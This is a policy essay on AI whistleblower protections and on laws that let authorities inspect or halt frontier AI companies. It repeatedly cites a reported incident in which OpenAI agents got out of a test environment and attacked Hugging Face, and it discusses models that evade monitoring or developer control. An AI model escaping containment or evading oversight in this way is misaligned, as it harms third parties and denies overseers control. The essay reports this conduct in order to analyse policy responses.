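The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with the authority to act.

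The bill protects people who report violations of federal law connected with AI, or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. A memo like Leopold Aschenbrenner's about foreign spies would count as a report of such a lapse. The bill also protects anyone who reports a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

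Courts have interpreted that phrase for government employees. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that a shortage of officers was making a parkway near Washington more dangerous, and the government later fired her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm might be, and found that her warning about traffic met the standard. She won her job back in 2011, about seven years after she spoke.

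An AI employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation including her legal costs. No contract could take these rights away or force her into private arbitration first.

The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is a flaw in the bill. No other federal whistleblower law contains it, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. An employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, even a cosmetic one. The bill softens this by protecting reports that the employee reasonably believes to be true. But when the first person to notice a danger tells her manager,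 the company has not yet had time to fail to respond, so a manager who fired her that afternoon might argue that the law did not apply. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase, and I think they are right.

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that they submitted an amendment on 24 June and that it was to "lie on the table", meaning the Senate could take it up later but did not have to. Grassley's original bill had gone to the committee that deals with labour on the day he introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no later step.

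The Great American AI Act would protect less than Grassley's bill. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presented the text in June for comment before any formal introduction. According to the same office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the act would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal AI law, with remedies like those in Grassley's bill. It would not cover reports of dangers that break no law. Bullock considers this a serious defect, because states such as California already protect reports of illegality. The omission is odd, since Obernolte also led the House version of Grassley's bill. The office of Lori Trahan, his Democratic co-author, has signalled that she may be willing to fix it.

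The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It is unclear whether these include SB 53's whistleblower rules. If they do, safety staff in California would lose their protection for reporting dangers that break no law, and would gain only a right to report illegal conduct, which they already had. None of these federal proposals is known to have become law by early December 2026.

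### The European Union's rules

The European Union also ties protection to illegal conduct, but it has made more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal. Since 2 August 2026, its 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. That act requires companies offering the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An employee who warns that her company is ignoring a large danger may therefore be reporting a breach of the law, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

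The directive protects contractors, volunteers, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. They can report a breach that is very likely to happen, and they can go straight to the authorities. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes that her employer retaliated, and the employer has to justify what it did. This makes her case easier to prove than it would be under SB 53 or Grassley's bill.

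She may even go public in some circumstances, as OpenAI's policy for its European staff acknowledges. Most frontier researchers work elsewhere, however. Someone in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but an Irish or French labour court probably cannot give her back an American job. (British law, which covers many of Google DeepMind's researchers, already protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law.)

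### Three warnings under each law

Suppose a safety researcher at a large AI company wants to warn an official. She might foresee that an agent will escape from a test, discover that a new model can no longer be monitored, or learn that the company has broken a public promise. The table assumes she works in California, except in the last row, where she works in the EU.

| Law | An agent may escape | A model can no longer be monitored | The company broke a promise |
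|---|---|---|---|
| Older American law | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Protected only if breaking the promise was illegal |
| SB 53 | Protected if she reasonably fears a catastrophe, or if the company is violating its framework | The same, though a catastrophe is harder to show | Protected if the promise is in the framework, or if the company made misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
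| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Protected once the company has failed to respond properly | Protected if she can identify a specific danger that the company is neglecting | Protected if the company broke federal law or is neglecting a specific danger |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Protected only if the company is violating federal AI law | The same | Protected if the promise is in the framework the act would require |
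| EU rules | Probably protected if the company is neglecting its duty to reduce systemic risk | Probably protected on the same ground | Protected only if the broken promise also breaches EU law |

Suppose an OpenAI researcher had warned in June 2026 that the company's agents could get out of their test environment. For SB 53 to protect her, she would have needed reasonable cause to fear something far worse than the attack on Hugging Face, which did nothing like $1 billion of damage. The runaway botnet that Dario Amodei later described is one example. It would be simpler to show that OpenAI was violating its own framework, but that framework covers internal models only "in some cases", so there might have been no violation to report. It is also unclear whether EU law would have protected her, because the AI Act's duties are clearest for models already on the market.

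Grassley's bill would fit her case better, at least after her managers had dismissed her warning. Two OpenAI employees were reportedly told before the breach that testing had to move fast, and that answer would be good evidence of a failure to respond.

The warning about monitoring is harder to fit into any of these laws, because losing the ability to see what a model is doing does not itself injure anyone. The researcher has to explain what harm could go unnoticed. Reporting that "nobody can read the new model's reasoning" would be weaker than reporting, to use invented figures, that the monitor missed 40 of the 100 acts of sabotage her team had planted and that the model can launch training runs by itself. She could not accuse the company of concealment if it had announced the problem when it released the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

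Whether a researcher can report a broken promise under SB 53 depends largely on where the company made it. A large developer must follow its published framework, so she can report it for breaking a promise made there. Outside the framework, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that sincerely promised 20% of its computing power to safety and later changed its mind has not necessarily misled anyone, but it probably has if it tells the public that it is providing 20% while providing 5%.

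Staff would gain another protection if their company sold shares to the public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, and the Supreme Court has extended that protection to employees of those companies' contractors. A researcher at a listed AI company could rely on the act when reporting that the company had lied to investors about its safety tests, even if Congress never passed a law about AI.

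Under both SB 53 and Grassley's bill, a researcher's protection depends on whom she warns. Neither protects her if she posts her warning on X or sends it to a journalist, even if she is right and the danger is days away.

### Gaps that remain

Sayidali and colleagues identified three gaps in the federal proposals. First, the bills would stop a company from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against a whistleblower, but someone deciding whether to call a regulator may not know that. OpenAI's exit agreements worked this way in 2024. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits impeding reports to it, and can fine a company for imposing such an agreement even if the agreement silenced nobody. One penalty reached $18 million. SB 53 partly addresses the gap by forbidding companies to make contracts that prevent its covered employees from reporting, but those employees are a small part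 of the workforce.

Another gap affects people the company does not pay. Much of the testing of frontier models depends on outside researchers, academics and volunteers, whose access a company can cut off. Grassley's bill defines an employer as someone who pays for a person's work, so an evaluator paid by another organisation might have no protection if an AI company cut off her access after an unwelcome finding. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with written permission to use a non-public system. A company needs to be able to remove a tester who breaks its security rules, and it still could if it were required to show that this was the real reason.

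Sayidali and colleagues also worry that a court might not count lost equity as lost pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median pay of an engineer at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. If half of an engineer's pay is equity and the court counts only salary, double back pay for a year comes to $557,000, the same as she would have earned by keeping quiet. The doubling is meant to compensate her for the risk and deter the company, but here it would only replace her lost equity. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding one sentence that would make it unlawful retaliation to take back someone's equity.

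Many AI researchers also depend on an employer's sponsorship for their right to live in the United States. An engineer on a common work visa generally has about 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor or leave, while the Labor Department would have 180 days to decide her complaint. Gitau and colleagues recommend letting her stay and work while the case is open, because she could otherwise have to leave the country before winning her job back.

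### Secrets, security and false alarms

Companies worry most that these laws will expose trade secrets. The American laws and proposals limit this risk by protecting reports to officials and managers, who have less reason than a rival or a newspaper to spread a model's design. California exempts whistleblowers' reports from its public records law, and the Attorney General must consider trade secrets and national security before sharing the reports with other parts of government. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* considers the federal bill better than SB 53 because it protects more people and disclosures while respecting employers' legitimate interests.

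I am less sure about the second part. The bill lets an employee give information to any of the 535 members of Congress, many of whom have no staff able to judge or safely store a technical secret. The employee may also be liable under federal trade secret law. That law gives immunity to someone who confidentially tells an official a trade secret to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not clearly cover someone who reports a lawful danger. Congress could fix both problems by naming an office with secure systems and technical staff to receive these reports, and by giving immunity to anyone who tells that office about a danger.

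National security is a reason both to limit disclosures and to protect them. A careless disclosure could help a foreign government, but so could a company that ignores an employee who says its models are easy to steal. Grassley's bill would protect that employee, but only for lawful disclosures, so it would not excuse someone who leaked classified information. SB 53 is more cautious. It excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with the federal government, so it would be little help to a researcher worried about the military's lawful use of a model.

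Unfounded claims also do harm. A badly informed employee can waste investigators' time, and one who expects to lose her job for poor work might file a report to make herself harder to fire. Under both SB 53 and Grassley's bill, the employer would then have to prove its reasons by the stricter standard. A company with good records can do that, but a small contractor might settle instead. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of her report, which would also make tactical reports more tempting.

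The word "specific" helps somewhat to exclude speculation, and would favour warnings that an official can check. A researcher who tells a senator that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has described an enormous harm, but not which system would cause it, how or when. Under the considerations in Chambers's case, that forecast alone might well fail. A report that a particular test will run on Friday with an open internet connection would have a much better chance.

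### A protected warning can still go unanswered

Whistleblower protection has support in both parties, partly because it requires little of companies. They do not need a licence or approval for a model, and only have to refrain from punishing staff who warn. According to OnLabor, more than thirty senators from both parties belong to a caucus on the subject. Gitau and colleagues suggest that protecting staff who go public could be an alternative to heavier regulation, since companies could innovate freely and insiders would alert the public when a risk arose.

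That alternative works only if somebody acts on the alert. Under Grassley's bill, the Labor Department would decide whether a company had punished an employee and would have no reason to find out whether the model was dangerous. A court hearing a case under SB 53 would do much the same. Starting in 2027, the California Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the whistleblower reports his office has reviewed, but SB 53 does not require him to investigate any of them. The company must send monthly updates to an employee who reports anonymously, but those updates could say that it has taken no action.

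European rules go a little further. National authorities must follow up on reports diligently and normally tell the whistleblower within three months what they have done or plan to do, though they may decide that no action is necessary. Whistleblower laws do not give an official who wants to act the power to see the company's records or stop the work. A researcher could warn California's Attorney General that a test is badly contained and keep her job, but the company could still run the test the next day.

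## Laws that let public authorities inspect or stop AI companies

Laws on frontier AI differ in how much power they give public authorities. The weakest only require companies to publish or report information. Others let officials test the models, and some recent proposals would let a government block a model or limit how fast a company builds the next one.

### Disclosure in California and New York

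California's SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, a report on that model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

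*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach. It argues that legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to produce evidence that officials can check and legislators can use in writing later laws.

That only works if companies have to report the important events. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and began in a hacking test, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the breach.

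A plan from California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration would close this gap. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, and the deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two. The legislature was due to return on 7 December 2026 to consider the plan.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. The version legislators first passed would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to SB 53. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam's *United States: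 Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. An auditor could find that a company has broken its own framework, but none of these laws lets an official stop a model because it is dangerous.

### What the European Union can already do

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The act's duties for such models, which include testing and reporting serious incidents, have applied since August 2025. Models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

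The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model directly or through experts it appoints, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, the Commission can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which is $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

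The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, left these duties in place. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

On paper, the AI Office already has many of the powers that American legislators are still proposing. But a company that uses its strongest model only for internal research in California could argue that the office has no authority over that model.

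### How Washington withdrew two Anthropic models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it does not create mandatory licensing, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Just Security explained that Trump could not lawfully have made licensing mandatory through the order, because he cited no statute that would support it.

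Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days before. The department relied on export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic may have withdrawn the models for everyone because a company with so many online customers cannot easily tell which of them are foreign. Both models returned on 1 July.

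Export law lets officials act quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the usual public notice and comment, and from the usual kind of judicial review. The department could therefore act within days, without having to justify itself to the public.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributed the withdrawal to security fears. Outsiders still do not know what officials found in Fable 5, or what changed in the 19 days before it came back. In August, Sen. Mark Warner (2026) and four other Democratic senators complained of opaque standards and unpredictable oversight. By then the administration had reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for reviewing models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In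 early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported.

The administration also put pressure on OpenAI, which in late June limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers that the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not believe this should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Timothy Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) argued that the restriction showed Anthropic had not been singled out, and that the government was now in effect licensing models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reached much the same conclusion in October. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of licensing, "an arbitrary, post-hoc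 system".

The episode weakens the argument that governments are too slow to control AI, since one government took a leading model off the market in days. But a company cannot prepare for a standard it has never seen, and voters could not tell whether officials had found a real danger. Anthropic was already fighting the administration over military uses of its models, so people could reasonably suspect a grudge. They also could not tell whether officials restored the models because Anthropic had fixed something or because the officials had changed their minds.

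Officials also concentrated on the release of models. About two weeks after OpenAI agreed to limit the GPT-5.6 release, its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the model from customers did not make OpenAI's own test safer. An employee who knew about the test could have told the Commerce Department, but no published rule specified which facts would matter or required anyone there to reply.

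### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would replace this discretion with legislation. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) |
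|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Not generally required | Required for advanced models | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Who examines the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Liability | No special rule in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | No special rule in their comparison | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
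| Limits on pace | None | None | The regulator may limit growth in capabilities or in the resources that go into development |

The FRONTIER Act interferes least with companies and sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July would have federally licensed outside organisations review the largest developers. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to PolicyRisk, a provisional suspension order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final one would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

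The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues observe that it would, in effect, put the Trump administration's current practice into law. A company refused approval under a statute could at least argue that it had met the legal standard.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one that directly addresses pacing and recursive self-improvement. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it prohibit fully automated AI research. The Act's liability rule would also give companies a stronger financial reason to prevent accidents, as it would have for OpenAI if the company had expected to pay for all the damage its agents did to Hugging Face.

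The act's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would apply from July 2028, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might achieve full recursive self-improvement in 2027.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower proposal, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a structured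 test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

### What each bill would do with a staff warning

Suppose a researcher tells the government on Monday that a test planned for Friday could let agents reach the internet. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could stop the test only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard to show for an ordinary containment fault. The licensed reviewers could investigate the warning, but Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reports that the July bill required them to report to CAISI only twice a year. The MONITOR Act mainly provides the power to refuse approval for a release, which would not help if the company did not plan to release the model.

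The SAFE AI Act would come closest to helping her. A government evaluator working in the same building could hear the warning and examine the test environment the next day. The act calls for testing before a model is used internally as well as before it is released. Whether an evaluator could stop this test would depend on the standards CAISI wrote.

A warning that nobody can monitor a new model any longer would give authorities stronger grounds to intervene under all three. Reviewers under the FRONTIER Act could find that the company's safety framework was no longer adequate, officials under the MONITOR Act could withhold approval, and CAISI could require human oversight under the SAFE AI Act. A general forecast of extinction could influence the limits CAISI set on the whole industry's pace, but it would not justify an order against any particular model.

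Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not mention any duty for officials to respond to a warning. Congress could add one at fairly little expense, for instance by requiring the regulator to decide within two working days whether to inspect, and to record its reasons. Officials could still make a bad decision, but they could not ignore the warning.

California's plan would also give officials more information and power. According to Wiblin, state-licensed evaluators would have full access to the people and information they need, and the state would see their findings unredacted. The state could order a shutdown if danger was imminent and the company was not acting. It could also cap the share of computing power a company gives to AI systems doing AI research. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, welcomed most of the plan but did not mention the cap.

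### Lawsuits that use the companies' own words

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. They sued under California's existing law against unfair competition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence.

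The plaintiffs take much of their evidence from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", Elon Musk's talk of "civilization destruction" and Dario Amodei's 25% estimate. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable harm. The plaintiffs write that the defendants are, unfortunately, "not wrong".

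These statements are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, and would make it hard for them to plead ignorance after an accident. They are weaker evidence that the danger is as large as the executives thought, or that developing a model is unlawful today. The plaintiffs also have to show that the companies have harmed them. The plaintiffs say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

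The suit could make companies less open about risk. If plaintiffs can use an executive's honest estimate against a company, its lawyers will advise executives to stop giving estimates, and may advise staff to stop putting their fears in writing. The disclosure rules behind Anthropic's prospectus encourage openness, but they do not require anyone to write an internal memo about a test.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relies more on records of what happened. His suit against OpenAI, filed four days later, includes 80 incidents that the company itself reported to his office. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The penalty alone might be small. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court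 counted 80 violations, OpenAI's business and its nonprofit would each owe $200,000, though the state may argue for a much higher count.

OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The objection is partly fair, since a court order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google, but that is also a reason to pass a law that covers all of them. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that order would also bind only OpenAI. None of these requests had produced a ruling by the end of November.

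### Objections to giving officials more power

Officials may not know enough to use these powers well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as CAISI's ability to test them, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The Washington Examiner article adds that many of the necessary tests do not exist yet, which it gives as another reason to license private specialists. But the institute notes that there are only about five frontier companies, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Nuclear regulators also began with a new technology and had to hire people who understood it.

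Rules can also be out of date by the time they take effect. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Rep. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the July version of the FRONTIER Act, calling Congress "a frustratingly slow process". A California law passed in 2027 would not normally apply until January 2028. A two-thirds vote could bring it into force at once, but fewer legislators might support the strictest version. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that a law should leave the technical details to people who can revise them. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, said that "freezing" perfect rules in place would not work. Legislators can make the power to inspect permanent and let a regulator update the tests.

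Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, may be harder to prevent. Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible AI work at Meta, co-wrote a paper that warns of capture and "regulatory moats" that protect established firms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The small number of experts adds to the risk. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers at OpenAI. Taking such jobs is legal and often sensible, but an official who hopes to work at a company may hesitate to block its model. Paying officials more and requiring them to wait before joining a company would help. So would having the government choose and pay the evaluators, even if the money came from a fee on the companies.

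The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries more about politicians. If a model needs government approval to reach customers, an administration can demand concessions in return, and might one day use them to restrict speech. The Fable 5 episode makes this fear harder to dismiss. It is a good reason to require published criteria, written reasons and quick court review, but not to go without a law, because the government withdrew Fable 5 without any AI licensing law. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders are a reasonable compromise because they let officials act at once but require them to justify a longer suspension.

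Trump has used competition from China to argue for lighter rules. RANE likewise warned that restrictions on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. This concern is serious if the rules are broad and foreign companies are close behind, but it is a much weaker objection to inspecting a test environment, which might take a few days and could prevent a leak that would help those rivals. To address the competition, Amodei again proposes protecting the American lead with tighter controls on chips.

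An international agreement would answer the objection more directly. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum than a meeting of allies. But the compact is still only a proposal, and Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law. Even if countries agree on principles, they will still need a way to check whether foreign companies follow them.

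### What the companies ask for and what they lobby against

AI companies have often supported regulation in general and opposed particular laws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a government agency should license powerful models. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of the AI Act that would have affected the company.

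California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to keep the ability to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Their objections may have been honest, and the bill also had critics with no money at stake. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, while Elon Musk supported the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, many of them from companies that opposed the bill, signed a letter urging Governor Newsom to approve it, but he vetoed it.

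OpenAI now backs the FRONTIER Act. The version introduced in July would have prevented states from adding their own requirements for audits and incident reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws and campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours regulation. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

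Anthropic's record is more mixed than its reputation suggests. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it, which is longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted (about two and a half days).

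The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had publicly endorsed.

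Anthropic had just lost two models to an unexplained order, so it had good reason to want a judge involved. But the draft went well beyond protection from arbitrary officials and would have made it hard for careful officials to act. Anthropic defended it as sensible policy. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

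Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published a much stronger proposal. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm even when they follow the rules. Companies would have to assess the risks of training and internal use, host evaluators and submit to mandatory tests. The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safety. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence outright, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." If Anthropic is sincere, its lobbyists will now argue for the November proposal rather than the October draft.

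One of Amodei's rules would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help develop its successors. For now, Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. It may well be unable to wait longer while its rivals do not wait at all, but its planned wait is still about seven to eleven weeks shorter than the one its chief executive thinks the law should require.
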